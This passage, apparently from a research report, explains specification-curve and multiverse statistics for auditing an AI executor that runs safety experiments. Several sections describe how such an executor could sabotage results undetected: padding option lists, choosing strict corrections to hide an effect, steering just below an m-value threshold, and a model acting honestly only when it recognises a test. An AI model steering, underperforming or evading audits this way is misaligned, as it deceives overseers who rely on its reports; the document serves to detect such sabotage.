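For an audit, the plot should also show where the executor's result falls. *Visualizing vastness*, a guide to such plots, describes multiverse analysis as contrasting the author's preferred estimate with the range of possible estimates. In the imaginary safety experiment, the curve would run from −1 to 13 percentage points with a median of 6, and 363 of the 432 specifications (84%) would show a significant benefit from the training. If the executor reported 3 points, its result would fall toward the left of the curve, among the 16% of specifications that show no significant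 benefit.

### Testing the whole curve against "no effect"

A curve's share of significant results is not enough to show that an effect is real, because the specifications share data. If chance makes one estimate high, it makes most of the others high too. Even with no real effect, some datasets would therefore give hundreds of significant results and others none. An auditor needs to know how often a curve like the observed one would appear by chance if there were no real effect.

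Simonsohn and colleagues find out by creating datasets in which they know there is no effect:

1. Run all the specifications on the real data and summarise the curve in a single number, the test statistic.
2. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes. Each storm keeps its date, damage and deaths, but its name no longer has any connection with them.
3. Run all the specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same statistic.
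4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The hurricane analysis used 500 shuffles.
5. Calculate the joint p-value, which is the share of shuffled datasets whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

The published version of the method, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), offers three test statistics: the median estimate, the number of specifications with a significant effect, and Stouffer's method, which converts each specification's p-value into a Z-statistic and combines them. The 2015 version used the share of estimates with the same sign instead of Stouffer's method.

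In the hurricane data, 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least 37 significant specifications, so the joint p-value was 0.85. The median estimate of 1.63 extra deaths had a p-value of 0.46. The curve was similar to those expected if names had no effect.

Simonsohn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that sent fictitious CVs to employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer replies in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. The joint p-value was below 0.002. The evidence was weaker for another claim, that these applicants gained less from a better CV. The joint p-value was 0.03 when the test used the median estimate and 0.16 when it used the number of significant specifications. The test statistic is therefore another open choice, which the planner should settle before anyone sees the curve.

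An auditor of the safety experiment could adapt the shuffling if both arms answered the same scenarios. For each scenario, the auditor would toss a coin and, on heads, swap the labels "trained" and "untrained" in all 432 specifications. If all the estimates rose and fell together across shuffles, their median would have the same standard error as a single estimate, 2 points. A median at least 6 points from zero would occur in only about 0.3% of shuffles, and less often if the estimates moved more independently.

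Shuffling suits experiments because the researcher assigned the conditions at random. In survey data, it would also break the links between the variable of interest and the control variables. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* describes an alternative. For each specification *k*, the researchers subtract the estimated effect from the outcome, *y*ₖ* = *y*ₖ − *b*ₖ*x*ₖ, which leaves a dataset with no effect. They draw rows from it at random, using the same rows for every specification, and rerun the analysis. Repeating this 500 times shows what curves to expect by chance.

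This subtraction fails for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* that the usual model for such outcomes uses a scale where "yes" is plus infinity and "no" is minus infinity. Subtracting a finite effect from either changes nothing, so the data that should be free of the effect still contain it.

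The two teams also disagree about how well the joint test works when the statistical model is unsuitable. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, five specifications each gave false positives more than 40% of the time, but the joint test's false-positive rate stayed at or just above 5%. Girardi and colleagues added a confounder (a variable related to both the supposed cause and the outcome) and found rates above 5% in most comparable cases. Both teams' methods kept the rate to 5% for ordinary linear models.

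### Correcting for a search

An auditor can't tell from a significant joint test whether to believe the particular result the executor reported. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, start from the worst case, in which somebody runs every specification and reports the smallest p-value.

One example is a study that claimed women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy had more sons. The p-value was 0.0034, but the researchers had also tested many other foods. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one food produced a p-value that small about 28% of the time, so the adjusted p-value was 0.28.

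The minP adjustment applies the same reasoning to specifications:

1. Run all *K* specifications on the real data and take the smallest p-value, *p*.
2. Shuffle the data to remove any effect.
3. Run all the specifications on the shuffled data and record only the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat many times. Mandl and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles.
5. Calculate the share of shuffled datasets whose smallest p-value is no larger than *p*.

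That share estimates the adjusted p-value, P(min(*P*₁, …, *P*ₖ) ≤ *p*), where *P*₁ to *P*ₖ are the p-values that the specifications would give by chance if none had a real effect.

Mandl and colleagues tested minP with hospital data on whether patients' blood oxygen during brain surgery affects later complications. Five choices gave 48 specifications. When the researchers replaced the real complications with random ones, at least one specification was significant in 70–76% of datasets. Running 24 to 28 independent tests would give the same chance of at least one false positive. With minP, that chance fell to 5%.

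The simplest alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of specifications. It limits false positives but misses more real effects, because it treats 48 similar analyses as 48 separate chances of a false positive. The minP correction is milder when the specifications are similar, because their p-values then tend to be small in the same shuffles.

A test based on the smallest p-value (minP) can also detect an effect that a test based on the median estimate misses. Mandl and colleagues imagine 99 unsuitable analyses that find nothing and one good analysis that finds a real effect. The median estimate would be about zero, so the median test would miss the effect, while minP would probably detect it. An executor could therefore conceal a real effect more easily under the median test than under minP by padding the list with poor options.

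However, minP is sensitive to a single specification that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the training made the model write fewer unreadable answers without making it more honest. The specifications that count unreadable answers as deceptive would show a real difference. minP would correctly detect it, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the training reduces lying.

### Choosing a specification after seeing them all

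The guarantee behind minP holds when no specification has a real effect, which statisticians call weak control. If only some specifications have real effects, the guarantee can't be used to identify which ones. Girardi and colleagues' method, PIMA, provides strong control, which means that the chance of wrongly declaring even one specification significant is at most 5% whatever the mix of real and absent effects, at least in large samples.

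PIMA works by splitting each estimate into contributions from individual observations. For a linear model, the contribution of observation *i* is proportional to

νᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ),

where *x* is the variable of interest, *y* is the outcome, and the hats mark the values that the control variables predict. If *x* and *y* tend to be above or below their predictions together, most contributions are positive and their sum is large. If *x* has no effect, positive and negative contributions are equally likely to appear and largely cancel.

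To imitate "no effect", the researchers flip the sign of each contribution at random and add them up again. They flip the same observations in every specification, which preserves the similarity between specifications without anyone having to model it. They repeat this many times, and each time they record the largest standardised sum among the specifications. Comparing the real sums with these records gives three kinds of result:

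- A global p-value for whether at least one specification has a real effect.
- An adjusted p-value for each specification, which stays valid even if a researcher picks a favourite after seeing all the results.
- A lower limit on how many specifications have a real effect, with 95% confidence. The researcher can calculate this for any subset of the list, including one chosen afterwards.

Girardi and colleagues applied PIMA to a survey of 2,268 people in Italy about a possible COVID-19 vaccine. They compared attitudes before, during and after the first lockdown, using three ways to model each of four control variables, which gave 3⁴ = 81 specifications. Attitudes before and after the lockdown differed in all 81. They could be confident that attitudes during and after the lockdown differed in at least 29, but could not confirm a difference between attitudes before and during it in any.

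These guarantees depend on the list of specifications, which Girardi and colleagues require researchers to fix before seeing results. Every specification must also adjust for all the important confounders. When the team left two of these confounders out of every model in a simulation, each model gave false positives more than 30% of the time, and so did the combined test.

A recent extension, *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026), covers clustered data. An AI experiment that collects several answers to each scenario would need it, because answers to the same scenario tend to resemble each other.

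### When the executor wants a null result

Statisticians designed minP and PIMA to stop researchers from exaggerating, but an executor that wants to hide an effect could misuse them. In the safety experiment, an ordinary significance test requires a difference of about 4 points. A Bonferroni correction for 432 specifications raises that to about 8 points, which only 118 specifications (27%) reach. The median result of 6 points would no longer be significant. The other corrections lose less statistical power, but Girardi and colleagues warn that pointless specifications reduce PIMA's power too. An executor could therefore propose a long list of specifications and a strict correction, then report a typical result as non-significant while appearing unusually careful.

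The planner can prevent this by testing the full list of specifications instead of correcting only the executor's chosen result. The largest benefit in any specification is 13 points, or 6.5 standard errors, which would remain significant after any of these corrections.

A non-significant test across all specifications wouldn't prove that the training is useless, just as a single non-significant result wouldn't. PIMA's lower limit has the same weakness, because a lower limit of zero specifications with an effect doesn't rule out an effect in all of them. To support a claim of no worthwhile benefit, the confidence intervals would have to exclude one, but only 33 of the 432 specifications (8%) have an interval that excludes a benefit of 6 points.

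### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Joint tests and adjusted p-values concern whether an effect exists. An auditor who suspects steering also wants to know how unusual the reported result is among the alternatives, and Miao and colleagues designed the m-value to measure this. It compares the reported result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on other hypothetical data.

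Let *t*₀ be the reported result, and let *T*(*A*) be the result of running analysis *A* on the same data. Let Π be a probability distribution over acceptable analyses, which gives the chance that an analyst would choose each one. The two-sided m-value is

*m*(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{P(*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀), P(*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀)}.

To compute the m-value, the auditor finds the share of specifications with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it, then doubles the smaller share. If the executor had picked its analysis at random from Π, the m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would be below 0.05 5% of the time, or slightly less when many specifications give the same result.

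The auditor can calculate the m-value directly from a complete list of specifications. When there are too many possible analyses to list, Miao and colleagues use AI agents to sample them, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, and of a neutral researcher.
2. Several agents with each description analyse the data independently. Software logs every specification they try as well as the one they prefer.
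3. Other AI agents check the logged specifications, repair some and reject those with major errors.
4. The remaining specifications serve as Π, and the auditor calculates the m-value from them.

On immigration and welfare, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each of the three descriptions. The agents tried about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, meaning that more immigration went with less support for welfare. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A Z-statistic beyond about ±2 is significant, so this range includes significant results in both directions. In terms of effect size, the range was 2.8 times as wide as the average specification's confidence interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

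Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random choice. One team's analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result at least as negative. Among significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. Significant results are naturally more extreme, but only 16.7% of the agents' significant results had an m-value that low.

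They interpret this excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That is possible, but the excess may instead arise because people analyse such data differently from Claude. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried. The agents' specifications had also been reviewed and repaired, while a human specification needed only a usable Z-statistic. And the human teams had less reason than usual to select striking results, because Breznau and colleagues had promised them co-authorship whatever they found.

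### How the reference set changes the m-value

An m-value is only meaningful relative to the distribution of analyses behind it, and Miao and colleagues say that users must declare that distribution. They also warn that the result depends on the agent software, the descriptions and the prompts. When they rebuilt the reference set with Codex, the new m-values ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). The old and new m-values fell on the same side of 0.05 in 93% of cases, although about 77% would be expected by chance because most values are above 0.05. This is good evidence that switching between these two agents matters little, but both received the same instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the instructions matter.

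Sampling would give an m-value of 0.05 a standard error of about 0.005 if the 4,392 specifications were independent. But they came from only 60 runs, and specifications within a run resemble each other. If each run contributed just one independent result, the standard error would be about 0.04. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, so Miao and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

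Counting every combination of choices once gives a rare choice the same weight as a standard one. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* points out that a study with many independent analysts is like a multiverse analysis that weights each choice by how often analysts make it.

In the safety experiment, a report with a shift of −5 has an m-value of about 0.065 if the three judges get equal weight. If 80% of researchers would use the judge that lowers the difference and the rest would split evenly between the other two, the m-value rises to 0.12. If only 10% would use that judge, the m-value falls to 0.04. The data and the report are the same in all three cases, but only the last m-value is below 0.05.

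Adding poor options to the list has a similar effect. With the extra judge and prompt template from the earlier example, the m-value of the fully steered report rises from 0.005 to 0.125. The executor therefore shouldn't choose the weights or write the descriptions for the agents, for the same reasons it shouldn't write the list.

### Catching a steered report or relying on it less

In the safety experiment, 69 of the 432 specifications from the original list have a shift of −3 or lower. With equal weights, a report with a shift of −3 therefore has an m-value of 2 × 69/432, or about 0.32.

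| Shift | Reported difference | Significant benefit? | m-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | Barely | 0.55 |
| −3 | 3 | No | 0.32 |
| −4 | 2 | No | 0.15 |
| −5 | 1 | No | 0.065 |
| −6 | 0 | No | 0.019 |
| −7 | −1 | No | 0.005 |

A shift of −3 is enough to hide the benefit, but an auditor who investigates m-values below 0.05 would catch only shifts of −6 and −7. Of the 69 specifications that hide the benefit, 65 would escape investigation. An executor that knew the threshold could avoid being caught by stopping at −5. If the auditor raised the threshold enough to catch a shift of −3, they would also investigate 32% of honest executors.

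The m-value is just as permissive on the immigration question. One agent could report a Z-statistic of −4 and another a Z-statistic of 2.5. Both results would be significant and lead to opposite conclusions, but neither result would have an m-value below 0.05.

Publishing the whole curve works better because it doesn't depend on detecting that the executor steered its result. Readers can see that the median is 6 points and that 84% of the specifications show a significant benefit, whether the executor reports 3 points, −1 or nothing. If the planner announces in advance that they will rely on the curve, the executor also has less to gain from steering its own report.

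The specification curve replaces the executor's judgement only on the listed choices. The executor can still affect every specification at once, for example by training the model badly. The median result can also be misleading if the list contains many poor options.

Steering is easier to detect over many experiments. An honest executor choosing at random would have a shift of −3 or lower 16% of the time. The probability of this happening in three similar experiments in a row would be about 0.4%, and in ten in a row roughly one in 90 million. A company could record where each executor's results fall on their curves and look for a consistent direction, even if no single result is extreme.

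### Why an extreme result doesn't prove intent

Some honest executors will get extreme results by chance. In the safety experiment, eight of the 432 specifications have an m-value below 0.05, counting both ends of the curve. A laboratory that ran 1,000 such experiments with honest executors choosing specifications at random would therefore expect about 19 results below that threshold. If sabotage were rare, most of the executors investigated because of such results would be innocent.

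An extreme result can also come from unusually good work. If most of the listed options are mediocre, a careful executor that always picks the best one may get a result far from the median. The auditor should check whether the executor's choices are better than the alternatives before treating the result as suspicious.

If results lean in the same direction across many experiments, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the pattern doesn't reveal a motive. The executor may be biased, or may just always use the same cheap judge. Showing sabotage requires other evidence, such as a log of the executor trying several judges and concealing all but one.

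A typical result doesn't prove that the executor was honest either. An executor could steer just far enough to change the conclusion, or steer through a choice that nobody listed. It could also steer in opposite directions, for instance by tampering with training to shrink the benefit and then choosing a favourable judge so that the final figure looks normal.

Agreement among specifications also does not show that they are correct. In Girardi and colleagues' simulation with missing confounders, every specification had the same flaw, so comparing them could not reveal it. The same could happen in the safety experiment if the trained model recognised the scenarios as a test and answered honestly for that reason. All 432 specifications would then exaggerate the benefit, and their agreement would make the mistake more convincing.

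## What closing and auditing choices cost

Closing choices takes people's time before an experiment starts. Auditing them afterwards takes computer time and more of people's time than one might expect from the low price of computing.

### The time a plan takes

*Pre-Analysis Plans* (Ofosu and Posner, 2021) reports a survey of researchers from two networks that run experiments in politics and development. Of those who replied, 88% usually spent a week or more writing a plan, and 26% spent over a month. About a third said that writing a plan had delayed the project, but 64% thought the time was worth it, and about eight in ten had found something that improved their procedure or analysis. A third of all respondents saved at least as much time later as they had spent on the plan. Only 155 of the 664 researchers contacted replied, and most of those had already registered a plan, so they may like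 plans more than their colleagues do.

All this work still left many choices open. Ofosu and Posner also examined 195 plans registered up to 2016. Of these, 68% specified the exact statistical model, but only 37% gave the method for standard errors, 25% covered missing data and 8% covered outliers. Just 3% relied on a standing document of defaults like the Green Lab's. A plan that closed every choice would presumably take even longer to write, and most researchers don't think one is necessary. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 519 researchers, and only 27% thought a preregistration should specify every regression and test.

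Time spent on a plan also competes with other work. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, point out that researchers about to launch an experiment may have to choose between planning the analysis in detail and double-checking the randomisation, which they can't redo later. They recommend short plans in most cases, partly because readers can get lost in the detail of a long plan with several amendments. They make an exception when somebody involved has a stake in the result, and an AI executor with unknown preferences fits that exception.

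An AI system could draft a detailed plan in minutes, but the planner would still have to read it, and someone would have to compare it with the finished work. People often skip that comparison. In 14 of the papers that Ofosu and Posner checked, the statistical model differed from the planned one, and only one of them mentioned the change.

### What a fixed plan gives up

*Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (Olken, 2015) argues that specifying a whole paper in advance is close to impossible. Suppose a paper has one main table and ten follow-up tables, each result can be positive, zero or negative, and each result determines the next question. The researcher would have to write out 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible regressions, nearly all of which would turn out irrelevant.

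Plans also can't include rules for events that are too strange to foresee. Olken describes a study of scholarships in Kenya in which lightning struck a school. Some local people blamed the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew. The researchers then had a legitimate reason to analyse the remaining schools separately.

Researchers also learn about their data by working with them. For example, an unexpectedly large standard error may reveal that a variable has extreme values. Olken suggests finalising the statistical part of a plan on data without condition labels, which still allows some of this learning. But someone may need the labels during the run to check that nothing is going wrong. Large medical trials give these two jobs to separate teams, which most social scientists can't afford. AI agents are cheap enough to staff both teams.

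A fixed choice can also be wrong. In the imaginary safety experiment, a planner who closed all seven choices arbitrarily would in effect pick one of the 432 specifications at random. The executor could no longer steer the result, but the experiment would still have a 16% chance of missing the benefit. If the planner's laboratory then adopted those choices as defaults, later experiments would repeat any mistake.

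Coffman and Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, prefer repeating studies to writing pre-analysis plans. They argue that three to five replications correct even very inaccurate beliefs, if the researchers running them are only modestly biased. A World Bank blog post applies their argument to cheap experiments, where researchers can explore freely in one round and confirm the finding in another. Many experiments on AI models are cheap enough for this. But if copies of one executor run every replication and all steer results the same way, the replications will produce the same wrong answer.

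### The compute bill for the safety experiment

Auditing all 432 specifications takes much less computing than running the experiment 432 times, because the four scoring choices can be audited by rescoring stored answers. Only the temperature, the prompt template and the checkpoint require new answers.

The untrained model has no choice of checkpoint, so it needs 2 × 2 = 4 sets of 1,000 answers. The trained model needs 12 sets. That makes 16,000 answers. Three judges grade each one, for a total of 48,000 gradings, and everything else is arithmetic on the scores.

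| | One specification | All 432 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the untrained model | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Answers from the trained model | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Gradings | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Cost at an invented price of 1 cent per answer or grading | $40 | $640 |

The full audit therefore costs 16 times as much as one specification, with no new training if the executor saved its checkpoints.

When nobody can list the alternatives, an auditor can pay to have AI agents sample them. Miao and colleagues spent about $1.68 per agent run, or 1.6 cents per specification, and about $100 on the 60 runs behind their m-values for the immigration question. The runs alone would cost that much, so the total apparently leaves out the agents that reviewed the specifications. An auditor can reuse one set of specifications to check any number of reports on the same question.

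These prices are so low because the survey data already existed. An agent auditing the safety experiment would need new answers from both models and new gradings for each new prompt it tried, which would cost $40 per prompt. Trying 6,000 prompts would cost $240,000.

### Running fewer specifications

Some choices require a new training run for every option. Suppose a plan left open seven such choices, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the model processes in each training step), with two options each. Trying all 2⁷ = 128 combinations at a hypothetical $10,000 per run would cost $1.28 million.

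Running a random sample of the specifications is the simplest way to save money, but it saves little. In the safety experiment, a sample of 50 of the 432 specifications would still require nearly all of the 16,000 answers and about 80% of the gradings. An auditor could use it to estimate the share of specifications that show a significant benefit, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but it would have a 61% chance of including none of the four specifications with the lowest results. The auditor would do better to sample a few sets of answers and score each one in every possible way.

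A fractional factorial design tests a systematically chosen subset of the combinations. For seven choices with two options each, a standard design uses eight of the 128 combinations, which would cut the training bill to $80,000. For each choice, four runs use one option and four use the other, and the options for every other choice are split evenly within each group. The difference between the two groups' average results therefore estimates the effect of that choice.

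This works if the effects simply add up. If two choices interact, an eight-run design can make their joint effect look like the effect of a third choice. Any particular combination has only a 1 in 16 chance of being among the eight runs.

A surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the results of combinations nobody has run. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, use one for machine-learning experiments:

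1. Train models with an initial set of combinations spread evenly over the possible settings.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results. It predicts the result for every other combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Run the combinations that would most reduce the total uncertainty.
4. Repeat the fitting and running until the answer is clear enough.

Bell and colleagues first applied this to a dispute about two training methods, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam at low ones. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance difference. An executor could therefore favour either method just by choosing the learning rate.

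The next experiment shows why changing one choice at a time can mislead. Considered separately, the learning rate and the batch size each explained 3% or less of the variation in accuracy, so researchers using a design that assumed no interactions could have concluded that neither choice mattered. With interactions included, the figures rose to 19% and 15%, though both were uncertain. On two of the three datasets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate and the batch size increased together.

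All this work took 1,138 hours on graphics processors and cost about $775, but the models were small image classifiers. Bell and colleagues trained only one model per combination, so a lucky run could look like the effect of a good setting. They also discarded runs that failed or didn't fit the training data closely enough, which left 100 of 224 runs in the experiment on batch size. Which settings to search and which runs to discard are open choices too.

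A surrogate can miss rare combinations because it predicts similar results for similar settings, and an executor looking for a favourable result needs only one combination that works. Earlier researchers found that SGD lost its advantage when they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam that people usually ignore. Bell and colleagues found that tuning ε had almost no effect, but they accept that a more intensive search might find some benefit.

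Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, measured how well a surrogate estimates results. They had 544 ways to process brain scans for predicting people's ages. They ran 50, used a surrogate to estimate the accuracy of all 544, then ran every one to check. The estimated and true accuracies had a rank correlation of only 0.40, where 1 would mean the surrogate had ranked them perfectly. For identifying people with autism, the correlation was 0.55.

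Dafflon and colleagues call the first match generally good, and their surrogate did find regions with accurate methods. But an auditor placing one report among the alternatives needs a closer match than 0.40. When they set the search to find the best method quickly, it estimated the rest less accurately. An auditor may therefore need one search to map the typical results and another to find the extreme ones.

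However the auditor samples specifications, it should run the executor's own and draw the others only after the executor submits its report. If the executor knew the sample in advance, it could steer the result through a combination the auditor wasn't going to run.

### People's time and statistical power

Experts still have to judge which options are equivalent. The seven choices in the safety experiment have 17 options, which form 13 pairs of alternatives for the same choice. If five experts each spent ten minutes on every pair, they would need about 11 hours in total. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would cost about $1,100, more than the $640 compute bill. Judging all 432 complete specifications in the same way would take 360 hours, but it would catch options that are sound individually and work poorly together.

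Experts may also disagree. Miao and colleagues' human reviewers had an average agreement of 0.30 about major errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging equivalence is a different task, but if experts agree as weakly on that, a small panel's list will depend heavily on its members.

Correcting for many specifications makes real effects harder to detect. With a true benefit of 6 points and a standard error of 2, a single planned test detects the benefit about 85% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 432 specifications reduces that to about 20%. If the planner first closes three choices with the Pre-SPEC checklist, leaving 16 specifications, the chance of detection is about 52%. The minP adjustment loses less power than Bonferroni, but closing choices still helps.

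An auditor could instead explore the specifications on half of the scenarios, pick one and test it on the other half. Mandl and colleagues warn that splitting data this way can greatly reduce statistical power. In the safety experiment, the standard error would rise to 2.8 points, and the final test would detect the benefit only about 56% of the time.

### False alarms when sabotage is rare

Auditing could lead a company to investigate many honest executors. Suppose it audits 1,000 experiments, ten of which executors have sabotaged, and flags every report with an m-value below 0.05. If honest executors pick specifications at random, the company will flag 5% of their reports, or about 50. If it also flags half of the sabotaged reports, it will have about 55 to investigate, and only five will be sabotaged.

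| Rule for investigating | Honest reports flagged | Sabotaged reports flagged | Share of flagged reports that are sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-value below 0.05 | about 50 | 5 | 9% |
| m-value below 0.32, assuming this catches every saboteur | about 317 | 10 | 3% |
| m-value below 0.05 in two experiments, in the same direction | about 1 | 2 or 3 | 67% |

If each investigation takes ten hours, the company spends about 545 hours under the first rule to find five saboteurs, or 109 hours per saboteur. If one experiment in 1,000 were sabotaged, only 1% of the flagged reports would involve sabotage.

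Requiring a second extreme result removes nearly all the false alarms, but the company has to wait for another experiment and misses about three-quarters of the saboteurs. The calculation also assumes that an honest executor's choices in one experiment are unrelated to its choices in the next, which isn't true if the executor always uses the same judge.

False alarms do less harm if a flag only prompts the company to rely on the whole specification curve or repeat the experiment than if it leads the company to withdraw a model or discard good research. Retraining executors to avoid flags could also teach a saboteur to stop just short of the threshold.

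### Which choices to fix, replay or log

A planner can reduce the work of closing and auditing choices by sorting them before the run. If a choice has a good default, the planner should fix it. If it has no good default but could change the result and takes few resources to vary, the auditor should replay it. For any other choice, the executor should log what it did and save whatever an auditor would need to try the alternatives later.

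| Choice | Extra work to try the alternatives | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 4,000 gradings | Replay | No judge is clearly best, and judges may have preferences |
| Unreadable answers | Arithmetic | Fix: count as not deceptive | The estimand settles it |
| Checkpoint | 2,000 answers and their gradings | Fix: use the last | It is a reasonable default |
| Cut-off for deception | Arithmetic | Replay | Neither cut-off is standard, and trying both is free |
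| Temperature | 2,000 answers and their gradings | Log | Neither value is clearly better, and a small effect would be hard to see |
| Prompt template | 2,000 answers and their gradings | Replay | Wording can have large effects, and there is no standard version |
| Ambiguous scenarios | Arithmetic, once somebody has marked them | Fix: keep them | The estimand covers all 1,000 scenarios |

The decision is less clear for temperature than for the other choices. In the example, switching it changes the difference between the arms by 2 points. But the models would have to write new answers, which would typically change the difference by about 2.8 points through chance alone, so an audit of this size couldn't measure the effect reliably. The same would be true of the prompt template if its effect were as small, but prompts can have much larger effects.

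The planner can make a choice and still have it logged, for example by drawing the temperature at random and having the executor record it. For the three replayed choices, the plan should name the options used for the headline result, so that the executor makes none of the seven choices. Logging matters most for choices that nobody foresaw, such as deciding why a training run failed. Storage also adds expense. One checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 gigabytes.

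This leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications, which need 4,000 answers and 12,000 gradings. At 1 cent per answer or grading, the experiment and its audit cost $160 instead of $640. If the effects of the fixed and logged choices cancel out, the 12 results range from 3 to 9 points, and 11 show a significant benefit. If keeping the ambiguous scenarios and using the drawn temperature both lower the difference, the results range from 1 to 7 points, and only seven are significant. An auditor could then test the other temperature for another $160.
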